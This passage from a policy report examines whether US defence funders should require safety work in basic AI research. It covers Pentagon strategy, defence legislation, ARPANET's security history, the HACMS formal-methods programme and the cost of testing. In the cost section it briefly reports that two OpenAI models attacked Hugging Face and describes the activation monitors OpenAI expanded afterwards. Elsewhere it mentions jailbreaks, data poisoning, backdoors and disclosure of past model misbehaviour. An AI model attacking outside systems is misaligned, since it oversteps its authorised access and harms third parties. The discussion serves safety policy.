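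The second scholar's one-year term was supposed to start in December 2024 or January 2025 and would have ended around the beginning of 2026. It is unclear whether the post has continued. Because the job lasts one year and DARPA created it voluntarily, the agency can end it simply by no longer advertising it.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon's leadership issued an AI strategy that treats delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, the strategy calls for the armed forces to be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a main criterion when choosing suppliers. Exercises and experiments that make no meaningful use of AI may lose resources.

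The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly to deal with "blockers". These include the rules on testing and evaluation, certification, and authorisations to operate (the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks). The board can waive any requirement not set by statute. This does not abolish testing, and the board could use the power sparingly, for instance to drop a security check that repeats an earlier one. But an official who wants to keep a test may now have to defend it to a board set up to remove obstacles.

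If a Pentagon policy required DARPA's teams to do safety work, the board could presumably use that power to exempt a team that complained of delay. It could not waive a requirement that Congress had written into law, unless the law itself allowed exceptions.

Another order required contracts for AI services to include, within 180 days, standard wording that allows "any lawful use". Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This wording moves decisions about acceptable use from the company to the government. It applies to finished services, so a university studying a model's inner workings would rarely encounter it.

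A separate memorandum of the same date affects research more directly. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering the Pentagon's only chief technology officer and puts DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the office responsible for AI in one group under that official, who could therefore introduce a common safety condition for much of the Pentagon's early AI work. However, the memorandum's stated purpose is to get new technology to the armed forces faster.

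### The defence act for 2026

According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, and most federal AI legislation passed since late 2022 has been part of one. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, has nearly two dozen provisions on AI.

Section 1533 is the most relevant to safety. It requires a team of technology officials to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, documentation, testing, security and the ethical principles. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Congress let the Pentagon set the required level of performance, partly because figures written into law could soon be out of date.

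Under the January strategy, the armed forces could have access to a model months before it has to be assessed. If a company released a model on 1 March 2027, they should have access to it by the end of that month. The assessment framework would not be due for another two months, and the assessment itself could wait until January 2028. By then the company would probably have replaced the model.

Section 1533 also excludes research from its definition of a "major" AI system. The system must have at least 500 users a year within the Pentagon, and the definition excludes anything that is used only for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not gone into operational use. A program that summarises meetings for 100,000 staff would count, but an experimental model that 30 researchers are training to plan air strikes would fail both conditions.

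This kind of limit keeps the work manageable, since the Pentagon could hardly assess every student's test program. But Basumallik and colleagues argue that the excluded systems may include the most powerful and least closely watched ones. The team must also set up "governance structures" for developing models. The act does not define that term, and the Pentagon could interpret it to include research, but the act does not require it to.

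Two other sections deal with security. Section 1512 requires a policy to protect every AI system the Pentagon uses from threats such as poisoned data and "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Section 1513 requires security standards for companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The Pentagon must put these standards into its procurement regulations "or take other similar action", and must weigh the drawbacks of slower development against the benefit of lower risk.

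Section 1513 could apply to some research teams, because DARPA hires companies to develop AI. But the procurement regulations do not cover grants or "other transactions", so teams funded in those ways might be exempt unless the Pentagon also writes the new rules into their agreements. The rules also address only security, which is one kind of safety work.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* creates a committee of senior officials on the future of AI. Its first task is to write a policy for evaluating and managing systems more advanced than any that now exist. The committee must report by 31 January 2027 and closes at the end of that year. It has no staff or budget of its own and must meet only once every three months. It could recommend safety conditions for research, but the act does not require it to impose any.

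Section 224, in the act's research title, also orders the Pentagon to set up one or more institutes for AI research on national security, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. Like AI Forge, these institutes could study safety without imposing any requirements on research done elsewhere.

### Bills for 2027

The House and Senate both released text for the 2027 act on 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) called its text negotiated, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two versions still differed. The bill was not yet law on 9 December.

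The research title of the U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has more than 30 sections, and none of their headings mentions safety work in AI research. The closest is section 234, which sets up a trial of software that automatically checks the data security of AI systems. Section 216 writes the Pentagon's research security programme into law, and section 221 extends a limit on funding for fundamental research with certain academic institutions. Congress is therefore willing to attach conditions even to fundamental research, but those conditions concern who takes part in the research.

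Earlier drafts contained more safety requirements, mostly outside the research title. The Senate committee's draft of June 2026 would have written the review in Directive 3000.09 into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could not have set it aside. The draft would also have required autonomous weapons to have a way for operators to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms, and records of how they selected targets. It would have required the Pentagon's operational testers to check that such weapons work against an enemy who adapts.

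The same draft would have created a store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft proposed a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Such records could help researchers choose which problems to study, though most would come from systems well past the research stage. Negotiators often drop or rewrite such provisions, so the drafts are a poor guide to what the final act will require.

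Senators Banks and Gillibrand introduced their bill on AI contractors separately in October 2026. Vincent gives its full name as the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations, and companies would have to confirm at least every 90 days that the information they supplied was still accurate and complete. The 72-hour and seven-day reporting duties would be binding, but the accompanying guidance would be voluntary.

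The bill's threshold of $100 million in Pentagon AI deals is about 67 times the largest award in the first round of AI Forge, so a university laboratory would almost never reach it. The bill might still reveal something about research inside the large companies, because they would have to disclose past misbehaviour by models, and some of it probably happened during development. They would have to report only the misbehaviour they had found, with no requirement to look for more.

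S. 4656, another 2026 Senate bill before the U.S. Congress, comes closer to covering research. It would apply to agreements to develop, train or evaluate a model, as well as to supply one. But the model would have to be for the Pentagon's use, and the contractor would have to develop or provide a frontier model. A project that studies how models learn and publishes its results would probably meet neither condition.

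### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. The first part, a directive that defence staff must follow, puts into practice five principles similar to the Pentagon's: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. Each major defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for AI.

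JSP 936 covers planning, design and the choice of training data as well as testing and use, and it is not limited to weapons. It therefore starts earlier and covers more than Directive 3000.09. A team developing software to recognise vehicles, for example, would have to think about safety well before anyone decided to buy the software. The rules fit a project less well when it is not aimed at a particular system, because most of the questions are about what a system is for, who will use it and how it could fail.

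The European Defence Fund's rules go further in covering research. The fund has about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, roughly a third for research and the rest for development. Under Article 7 of the regulation that created the fund, applicants must assess the ethical issues in their own proposal, and the European Commission then screens every proposal with the help of independent experts. Proposals that raise serious issues receive a fuller assessment. The Commission can write conditions into the grant agreement that a research team must accept before it receives any money.

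Suppose a consortium wants to study how drones could share camera images and agree on what they show. The consortium would have to consider whether the method could help the drones attack people without human control. The fund does not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over attacks on people, except for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. If the concern were less serious, the Commission might ask for an independent adviser or a further report.

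The fund mainly supports applied research and development, but the regulation's definition of research includes fundamental research "where necessary", so the screening can cover work similar to the Pentagon's 6.1 projects. The regulation guarantees a review, which may or may not lead to safety work. An ethics expert may also spot an unlawful use of a technology more readily than a technical fault such as a badly chosen reward.

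### What binds a basic research project

A university team with a 6.1 grant must already get ethics approval before it experiments on people, and the Pentagon may check its foreign partners. A team that studies how neural networks learn, using public images and no human subjects, can meet these requirements without asking how its method might fail or cause harm.

No current American rule requires a basic research project to do safety work on its own AI. A DARPA manager can still choose to ask for such work in a solicitation and make later funding depend on it, as SemaFor's managers did with accuracy tests.

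## What is the case for requiring safety work?

Supporters of a safety requirement can draw on five arguments. Most people who make these arguments want something slightly different, such as more money for safety research or stricter checks on weapons. An argument can therefore be sound and still give no reason to require safety work in every research project.

### Early choices last

One argument is about timing, and it has three premises:

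- Researchers make design choices before anyone knows how widely people will use the result.
- Other people copy those choices into products, along with any flaws.
- A flaw costs much more to fix once many products depend on it.

If all of this is true, a funder should make researchers look for flaws while a design is still cheap to change.

Christopher Covino, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made a version of this argument in 2025. He wrote that software makers spent years putting features before security, and that AI developers can avoid repeating the mistake. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) point out that airlines, stock exchanges and federal agencies still relied on COBOL, a programming language from 1960. They thought the machine-learning models of 2020 could also stay in use for decades.

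Companies now replace their language models much faster than that, but the methods behind them last longer. Companies still use the transformer design from 2017, for example. AI is too young for a full test of the argument, so the best evidence comes from an older DARPA project, ARPANET, the computer network that became the internet.

### What ARPANET's builders knew about security

In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to link the computers of the researchers he funded so that they could work more efficiently. He hired Lawrence Roberts, who had turned the job down twice, to lead the project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet*. The network began with four computers, according to DARPA's *ARPANET* (2025), and carried its first message in October 1969.

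Experts had described the dangers of such a network before then. *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) listed ways information could leak from a computer that many people used remotely. An outsider could tap the lines or learn a password, and a programmer could plant a hidden fault. Willis Ware led computer science at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with many military clients. He expected attacks on civilian systems as well as military ones, and warned that the users of a private network might answer to no common authority.

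The journalist Fred Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that a former head of DARPA remembered showing Ware's paper to the ARPANET team. The team reportedly answered, "Don't saddle us with a security requirement," and said it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry 20 passengers for 50 miles. The details may be wrong, because Kaplan was relaying a decades-old memory and describes the paper as classified, although Ware wrote it for an open conference.

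There is firmer evidence that Roberts knew about the problem. In October 1967 DARPA organised a task force on computer security, with Ware as chairman, and Roberts later joined its steering group and technical panel. The task force's report for the Defense Science Board, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that engineers could protect a closed system, in which vetted people worked at guarded terminals over protected lines, but not yet an open one. The task force wanted designers to build in security controls "before the fact" and thought DARPA should fund some of the research. But the Pentagon classified the report, and Ware later wrote that industry and civilian agencies generally had no access to it. DARPA declassified it in October 1975.

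The engineers also discussed security among themselves. At a meeting in Colorado in January 1972, the computer scientist Peter Denning supported a proposal for the network to identify the sender of each message. Denning recalls in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) that most people in the room opposed it because they thought users had a right to be anonymous. Nearly two years later, Metcalfe (1973) warned other ARPANET engineers in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* that the network was "susceptible to security violations", partly because people chose passwords such as their initials or the name of their computer spelled backwards.

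Security stayed a low priority on ARPANET because its users mostly knew and trusted one another. David Walden, who worked on the network at the firm BBN, told Xconomy that anyone who misbehaved would have lost their job. His colleague Alex McKenzie thought they were building a prototype and that somebody would later design a better network without their mistakes.

In 1983 ARPANET adopted TCP/IP, the rules for addressing and delivering data that the internet still uses. The new design still did not check who was sending the data. Vint Cerf, who helped to design TCP/IP, said in an interview quoted in KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws* that adding encryption would have slowed him down. He thought security could come later.

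In 1989 the computer scientist Steven Bellovin described several attacks that exploited "serious security flaws inherent in the protocols". Some computers verified a sender by the address on the message, which an attacker could fake. A programmer could follow the protocols correctly and still reproduce this weakness, as expected from the argument about early choices.

The cost of adding security later is harder to establish. The research firm Gartner estimated that organisations would spend more than $124 billion on information security in 2019, but much of that presumably went on problems that a better network would not have prevented, such as faulty software and careless staff.

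### Would a requirement have made the internet safer?

A requirement to make ARPANET secure against strangers would probably have stopped the project, since Ware's task force found that nobody knew how to do it. Public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key, became public only in 1976. Despite its worries about security, the task force also asked the Pentagon to relax a ban on shared computers, because it thought too strict a rule would keep contractors and military centres from gaining experience and trying out solutions.

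A more modest duty might have worked better. DARPA could have required the team to write down its assumptions, above all that every user was known and trustworthy, and to review the design when that stopped being true. The change to TCP/IP was the obvious time for a review, since every computer on the network needed new software anyway. Ware's report had been public for more than seven years by then. The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that engineers had built an encrypted network for the defence and intelligence agencies, which was working by 1976. Its classified methods never influenced the civilian internet. In 1983 the military moved its own computers to a separate network, which protected the Pentagon but did not fix the old weaknesses for everyone else.

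Even a careful review could have led to the same design. The people who voted against caller ID had a serious reason, and a network that identified every sender would have made life harder for dissidents as well as hackers. KnowBe4 reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, resisted encrypting TCP/IP in 1978. If so, one part of the Pentagon might have blocked what another required.

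A requirement can also make the wrong method compulsory. Ricker (2026), in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, recalls how the government's computer security centre turned an academic model into a national standard. Bill Ricker worked on computer security at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that advises the Pentagon. Under the model, a program could not read information above its own security level or write information to a lower one. Its inventors had meant it as a first step towards reasoning about security, not as the solution. Ricker's colleagues also found that proving one layer of software secure did not make the layers above it secure. This is one person's memory of a different project, but a funder that made today's AI safety tests compulsory would run the same risk.

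ARPANET is therefore good evidence for requiring researchers to record known weaknesses and return to them later, but not for requiring them to solve every weakness before continuing.

### Is basic research too early for safety work?

The usual objection to requiring safety work is that basic research is too far from practical use for anyone to know the risks. Tompkins pointed out that ARPANET's builders did not foresee social media, and McKenzie says that nobody at DARPA or its contractors in 1969 expected a worldwide commercial network.

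This is a good reason not to make researchers predict how people will use their work, but they can often find a weakness without knowing the use. Ware, for example, recognised the risk of someone tapping a communications line without needing to foresee online banking.

Suppose a university team discovers a faster way to train image-recognition software. The team does not know whether the method will end up in phones or drones, but it can check whether the resulting models are easier to fool than models trained the usual way. If a printed patch fools the old models in 20% of trials and the new ones in 60%, anyone building on the method would want to know about the difference.

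The objection is much stronger for theoretical work. A mathematician who proves how quickly a learning method settles on an answer may have no model to test, and a compulsory safety section in her proposal would probably be padding. ARPANET is not good evidence about such work, because it was a working network with users, much closer to a prototype than to a proof. A sensible requirement would depend on whether a project produces something that can fail, which its budget category indicates only roughly.

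### Companies share the benefits of safety research

The economic argument behind AI Forge also applies to safety research. When a company does this research, competitors and the public share the benefit, so companies will do less of it than society needs, and government should pay for some of the rest.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) made this case to the White House in 2025, arguing that AI had become far more capable "without equivalent advances in model robustness, interpretability, verification, and security" because companies concentrate on commercial uses. Joe O'Brien of IAPS likewise wanted DARPA to choose problems that industry neglects, such as how AI systems interact with one another.

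Ware noticed a related problem in 1967. He wrote that if the law did not protect private information, its owner would pay only for protection against the threats he could see. The people described in the files were not buying the computer, though they might have much more to lose.

Yet IFP also argues that more reliable models would help American companies win customers around the world. If that is right, companies already have a commercial reason to make their models reliable. The two claims are compatible, since a company may earn back only part of the value of its research, but together they leave the size of the gap uncertain.

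Even a large gap justifies more safety funding but is only a weak reason for a requirement. A requirement on defence-funded projects would not reach the companies that spend too little, because the market leaders no longer depend on defence research money. IFP recognised this and proposed attaching security conditions to faster permits and more power for data centres, which those companies do want. The Senate bill that Vincent describes would similarly attach conditions to the Pentagon's purchases.

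A similar argument applies to research teams. DARPA's teams can lose their funding if they miss a performance milestone, while the harm from a hidden flaw falls on somebody else years later. This gives them much the same incentive as the companies to neglect such flaws, and in their case a condition on the grant would apply directly to the people who decide whether to look for them. However, nobody seems to have measured how often such teams neglect flaws they could have found.

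### Commanders need systems they can rely on

The military also has its own reasons to want safety work. Commanders will not use a system that may fail unpredictably, and they should not, because its mistakes can kill the wrong people. Safety research makes failures rarer or easier to foresee. On this view, it is part of making AI useful to the armed forces, and a military research programme that leaves it out is incomplete.

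IFP wrote in 2025 that poor reliability was holding back military use of AI. Bill Anderson-Samways of IAPS argued that so much depends on defence systems that they must withstand both unexpected failures and attacks by rival states. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the defence research organisation CNA, argued in War on the Rocks' *AI Safety* that the United States also needs safe systems because it nearly always fights alongside allies, who have to be willing to operate near them.

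If commanders refused unreliable systems in practice, developers would have to make their systems reliable to get them into service, and a safety requirement would add little. The case for requiring safety work therefore depends on commanders sometimes accepting systems they should refuse, and there are signs that they might. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI could select targets faster than people can check them. The warning doesn't prove what commanders do, but it is consistent with DARPA's own finding that people trust a system too much after it performs well at first.

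This makes a good case for testing weapons before use. It may also justify safety work in early research, depending on where the fault comes from. Arnold and Toner describe an imaginary Air Force program that recognises enemy vehicles in drone images. Insurgents steal its code and work out which painted patterns it mistakes for enemy vehicles. They paint these patterns on parked school buses and put harmless-looking ones on their own vehicles. Analysts, under pressure and used to trusting the software, order strikes that kill 140 children.

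A realistic test shortly before deployment might reveal that painted patterns fool the image-recognition software. Engineers would not learn from the test how to fix the weakness, because it comes from the way the software learned to recognise images. By then, the only choices may be to cancel the system or use it anyway. Earlier research could give them a better option, although a separate programme on deceptive inputs might do so just as well as a requirement on the original project.

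Lewis's article divides the risks in a similar way. He thinks government, industry and universities must work together on weaknesses common to all AI, such as unpredictability and vulnerability to tampering, while the military must deal with risks specific to a mission through its own experiments and research. Writing soon after an advisory board proposed the Pentagon's ethical principles, he complains that the department promised both ethics and safety but made a concerted effort only on ethics. He welcomes DARPA's work on explainable AI but does not think a few such projects amount to a systematic approach.

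### Researchers work on what the funder measures

A funder can also influence researchers through its tests. Teams try to improve on the measures that decide their ranking or their next payment, and the funder chooses those measures. Students learn these habits and take them into industry. If DARPA scored safety alongside performance, more researchers would treat safety as an ordinary part of good work.

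*Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), which summarises a workshop with more than 150 experts, gives the best support for the premise about tests. It states that technical progress in AI "has mainly been measured — and driven" by comparing algorithms on public datasets. DARPA's speech tests had the same effect on a smaller scale, as successful techniques spread quickly between teams.

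Publishing a second score could change which methods researchers copy. Suppose Team A's software recognises 95% of vehicles in ordinary images but 40% when someone has attached a printed patch, while Team B's recognises 93% in ordinary images and 80% with the patch. If DARPA published only the score for ordinary images, Team A would win and others would copy its method. If it published both scores, most people would copy Team B.

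Scores can also be misleading. Participants in the workshop warned that researchers may fit their methods too closely to one test, and that systems with high scores on narrow tasks often fail when someone makes the examples slightly harder. Team B might have trained on the same patches that DARPA used, and might do badly on others. Several speakers therefore wanted extensive tests with more than one measure, especially where safety matters. The economist Susan Athey added that a short-term measure can improve while the long-term result gets worse.

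With those precautions, this argument supports a limited requirement. In a programme that already scores its teams, DARPA could make a safety test part of the evaluation and let funding depend on it. This would not work for a project with nothing to score. Outside companies might join the test, as some did with speech, but frontier companies now choose many of their own benchmarks, so DARPA would probably have less influence over them than it had over speech researchers in the 1980s.

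### Does the Pentagon owe the public safety work?

The last argument is moral. Whoever creates a risk for others should make a reasonable effort to reduce it. Defence agencies pay for research that can create such risks, and most of the people exposed to them had no say in the matter. So the agencies should make sure somebody does the safety work, whether or not it helps the armed forces or earns anyone a profit.

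Few writers on military AI make the argument in this general form. Lewis comes close, but he relies on promises the United States has already made, to other governments and in its own AI strategy, to address the dangers of AI and use it to protect civilians. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to make sure the Pentagon upholds safety, ethics and its legal obligations when it develops military AI. That would cover development, but a study of how neural networks learn comes too early to count as developing a military capability.

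A defender of the Pentagon could reply that it creates little extra risk because industry would have produced most of the same technology anyway. That objection weakens this argument less than the economic one. A builder who leaves a hole in the pavement can't excuse himself by saying that another builder would have dug it. But the reasonable amount of effort depends on how large and foreseeable the risk is. Much basic research would need only a short discussion of known weaknesses, while a prototype that people will soon rely on would need much more.

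The argument also supports placing the duty on individual projects. A factory that leaks chemicals does not meet its obligation to its neighbours by sponsoring research into other factories' valves. Similarly, if DARPA funds a navigation system with a foreseeable fault, its separate work on interpretability does not protect the people the fault might hurt, so somebody has to examine the navigation system itself. This is the most direct case for a requirement, and it would hold even if no company ever used the research.

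### A duty on every project or a larger safety budget?

The most practical reply to all five arguments is that dedicated safety programmes may do more good than requiring every project to do a little safety work. If DARPA ran 100 AI projects worth $1 million each and required each to spend 5% on safety, each team would have $50,000 for it, which might pay for part of a student's time. The same $5 million in one programme could pay for specialists, computers and several years of testing. IARPA's work on sabotaged models needed that kind of concentrated effort.

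In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to increase their spending on safety and ethical use to at least a third of their AI research budgets. An agency could do this without requiring safety work from every project, by giving one third of its money to safety specialists and the rest to ordinary projects.

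The call had no legal force, and the Pentagon's current rules do not set a minimum share for safety. If DARPA spent $600 million a year on AI research, a third of that would be $200 million, far more than AI Forge's first awards would probably cost. DARPA has other safety programmes, so the difference between these figures is not its shortfall. Not everyone would count borderline programmes such as SemaFor as safety work, and an agency could get closer to a third by relabelling existing work.

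A bigger safety budget would answer the argument about companies and part of the argument about reliable weapons. It would not make the team behind an unrelated project examine its own design, as the moral argument and the argument about early choices require. Outside specialists can develop a better test, but they may never hear about a weakness the original researchers noticed and left out of their paper.

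Ricker gives a small example of how a duty can help in such a case. At a company where he worked after MITRE, outside auditors checked security, often by working from a checklist. He thought this kind of compliance fairly pointless, though better than none. But the auditors needed about a dozen findings for their report and did not much mind which. If Ricker steered them towards the fault that worried him most, he was likely to get the money and time to fix it, which he had not got by complaining.

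## What would a requirement cost, and would it slow research down?

A safety requirement uses money, time and computing power that a team could otherwise spend on its main research. The amount depends on what the funder demands. A researcher might list a method's known weaknesses in a few days, while outside specialists trying to break a prototype could need months. The Pentagon has never imposed a general safety requirement on its AI research, so there are no direct figures for what one would use. The best evidence comes from related work: drone software that DARPA's teams proved secure, fighter jets that AI has flown under flight-safety rules, and OpenAI's decision in 2026 to tighten its own controls.

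### What the money pays for

Staff would probably be the largest cost for a university team. Suppose a laboratory has to test how its drone navigation software behaves when satellite signals fail. Someone must design the tests, which may take skills the rest of the team lacks. The team also has to pay for test flights or build a simulator, run the software many extra times, and write up the results in a form the funder can check.

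A requirement would also leave teams less time to pursue new ideas, a loss that doesn't appear in any budget. A student who spends the spring testing one navigation method has less time to invent another. Most new methods fail, so the loss will usually be small. But DARPA looks for the rare idea that succeeds on a large scale, and nobody would notice if a requirement had crowded one out.

There is at least one published figure for the computing cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company expanded after two of its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step as it produces text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it monitors (the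 computing used to run a model rather than to adjust its weights). If a team spent $500,000 on running a model and another $500,000 on adjusting it, the monitoring would add about $100,000, or a tenth of its computing bill.

OpenAI's estimate applies to powerful models that use tools, and the company says the cost varies a lot between tasks. A project on recognising vehicles in photographs would need far less than that, because software that only labels pictures can't break into another company's computers.

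### When early safety work saves money

Safety work can also save money by catching a fault before it becomes expensive to fix. In an invented example, a $60 million research programme spends 5% of its budget, or $3 million, on safety. Without this work, the programme's results might lead to a product that engineers later have to redesign for $40 million. The safety work saves money overall if it lowers the chance of that redesign by more than 7.5 percentage points, for instance from 30% to 22%, because 7.5% of $40 million is $3 million.

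A third of the budget, the share that Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues proposed, would be $20 million. To save more than it cost, that spending would have to lower the chance of the redesign by more than 50 percentage points, which is impossible if the chance was only 30%. An agency could still have other good reasons to spend a third on safety.

The calculation also assumes that the research will lead to a product. If only one programme in five does, the $3 million has to cut the chance of a redesign by 37.5 percentage points in the programmes that succeed, because the money spent on the other four saves nothing. This makes safety spending harder to justify financially for basic research than for a prototype. But a flaw in a widely used method may affect many products. If five products would each need the $40 million redesign, the required reduction falls back to 7.5 points.

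Whoever pays for the safety work often doesn't get the savings. DARPA would spend the $3 million, while the Air Force or a private company would avoid the redesign years later. A DARPA manager with a fixed budget and a term of a few years therefore has little financial reason to do the work voluntarily, even when it saves the government money overall. The calculation also leaves out injuries the fault might cause, which for a weapon or an aircraft could easily matter more than the cost of a redesign.

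### What it took to prove a drone's software secure

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2016, is one of the best tests of whether engineers can build security into a real vehicle from the start. It used formal methods, the mathematical proofs that DARPA later tried to extend to software that learns. *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reports that the programme led to demonstrations on a small quadcopter and, in 2017, on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. A team of hackers tried to break into the helicopter's systems and failed.

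The HACMS teams relied on seL4, a very small program that controls which other programs may use a computer's memory and processor. If an attacker takes over the software for a drone's camera, seL4 can stop the attacker from reaching the software that steers the drone. The teams could therefore prove seL4 secure and concentrate on the few other programs that mattered most, rather than prove every program on the aircraft secure.

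Gerwin Klein and his colleagues, who developed seL4, reported in 2009 that they took about 2.2 person-years to design and write the program, which has around 8,700 lines of C code. Proving that the code met its specification took about 20 person-years. About nine of those went into reusable tools and methods, leaving 11 for seL4 itself, five times the effort of designing and writing it. They expected a similar proof for a new program of this kind to take about six person-years.

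At an invented rate of $200,000 per person-year, the 11 person-years of work on seL4 would cost $2.2 million. That is modest for a component that many aircraft can share, but prohibitive for a student's experimental code, which may change every week. Changing the code can also invalidate part of the proof, so proving a program correct makes most sense once its design has settled.

Even a finished proof depends on assumptions, for example that the processor works as its manual describes. The failed attack on the helicopter is encouraging, but only one team of hackers tried, with limited time, and another might have found a gap in those assumptions. HACMS also dealt with conventional software, which is much easier to prove things about than a neural network. The programme is therefore better evidence about the cost of securing the computer around an AI model than about the cost of making the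 model itself reliable.

Despite these results, few military programmes use the tools. Kathleen Fisher, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, told an audience in 2025 that the Pentagon had developed "learned helplessness" about software flaws and paid billions of dollars to fix them after attacks. Her office had funded the alternative, so she had an interest in promoting it, and Albon's article does not break down the billions. But if she is right about the cost, the slow adoption suggests that a successful demonstration is not enough when managers can leave somebody else to pay for repairs. Managers may also have judged the tools too difficult for ordinary engineers. DARPA has since run further programmes to make them easier to use.

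Software failures often cost users even more than they cost the people who repair the software. Albon describes how NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine in 2017, spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk and destroyed 50,000 of its computers in seven minutes. Maersk estimated the damage at about $300 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers, delaying flights and cancelling medical procedures. Formal methods might not have prevented either event.

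### The argument for speed

The Pentagon's current leaders object to delay more than to cost. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and concludes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Pete Hegseth, the department's head, addressed the strategy to its senior leaders and repeated the point in a speech that month. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said the department would now treat obstacles such as testing and contracting procedures as "operational risks".

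The strategy calls for troops to try AI systems continuously in the field and report back within days, so that developers can update them faster than an enemy can adapt. On this view, early use is a form of testing. A system that improves every week for a year could end up more reliable than one that spent the same year in a laboratory, where the tests left out field conditions such as mud on the camera. A force without the system isn't safe either. After flying in an AI-controlled F-16 in 2024, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, told the Associated Press, "It's a security risk not to have it" (Fortune, 2024).

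How well field experience can replace testing depends on what happens when the system fails. If a program for summarising meetings makes a mistake, someone can correct the summary and the developers can learn from it. If a drone attacks an ambulance, the developers also learn something, but only after people have been killed. Somebody also has to notice a mistake before developers can learn from it, and a hidden backdoor may cause no visible failure until an enemy uses it in a war. Field experience is a reasonable substitute for some testing when mistakes are minor, visible and reversible, but the strategy does not limit its claim to such cases.

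The claim is also mainly about putting systems into use, and so is the strategy's deadline for supplying new models. The results of a 6.1 project may take ten years to reach a product, so a few weeks of safety work on one would not interfere with that deadline or leave soldiers without equipment in the near term. The safety work could still slow the science if other researchers were waiting for the results.

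### Does testing cause the delays?

The Pentagon's office for operational testing studied the causes of delay in several dozen major programmes in 2011 and published a larger update in 2014. In both studies, most of the programmes had problems with performance, manufacturing or management. Difficulties in carrying out the tests, such as a shortage of suitable test sites, caused delays much less often. The office has also estimated that operational testing makes up around 1% of a typical programme's total cost.

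These findings make sense because tests often reveal problems that already existed. Suppose a radio overheats during a desert trial and engineers take six months to redesign it. The schedule would show those six months as part of the testing phase, even though a fault in the radio caused the delay. Without the trial, the programme would have finished on time, but soldiers would have discovered the fault in the desert and the radio would still have needed a redesign.

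The testing office has an interest in showing that testing is not to blame, and its studies deal mostly with large items of equipment. The 1% figure is a share of total costs, which include buying the equipment, sometimes in large numbers, so tests would take a bigger share of a research budget that pays for only one prototype. The studies make it unlikely that the Pentagon could eliminate most delays by testing less, but they do not prove that a new requirement on AI research would be quick or cheap to meet.

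Whether safety work slows a project also depends on when the team does it. A laboratory might need eight months to build a navigation system and two months to test it under attack. If it leaves all the tests to the end, the project lasts ten months. If a second group can test early versions while the first is still building, the project may take little more than eight months, although the laboratory still pays for the extra work. Small teams are less able to do this because the same two people may have to build and test the system.

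### How AI came to fly an F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme shows that a team can work quickly even when a mistake could destroy an aircraft. The programme used the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16, for the first dogfight in real aircraft between an AI pilot and a human one, as Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports. DARPA said in 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Engineers normally change flight-critical software, whose failure could cause a crash, slowly because they have to recheck it after each change.

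Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the AI off, though according to DARPA they did not need to during the dogfights. The team could fly software that nobody fully trusted because a failure of the AI did not have to cause a crash. Without these safety measures, the team could hardly have tried new versions in the air so often.

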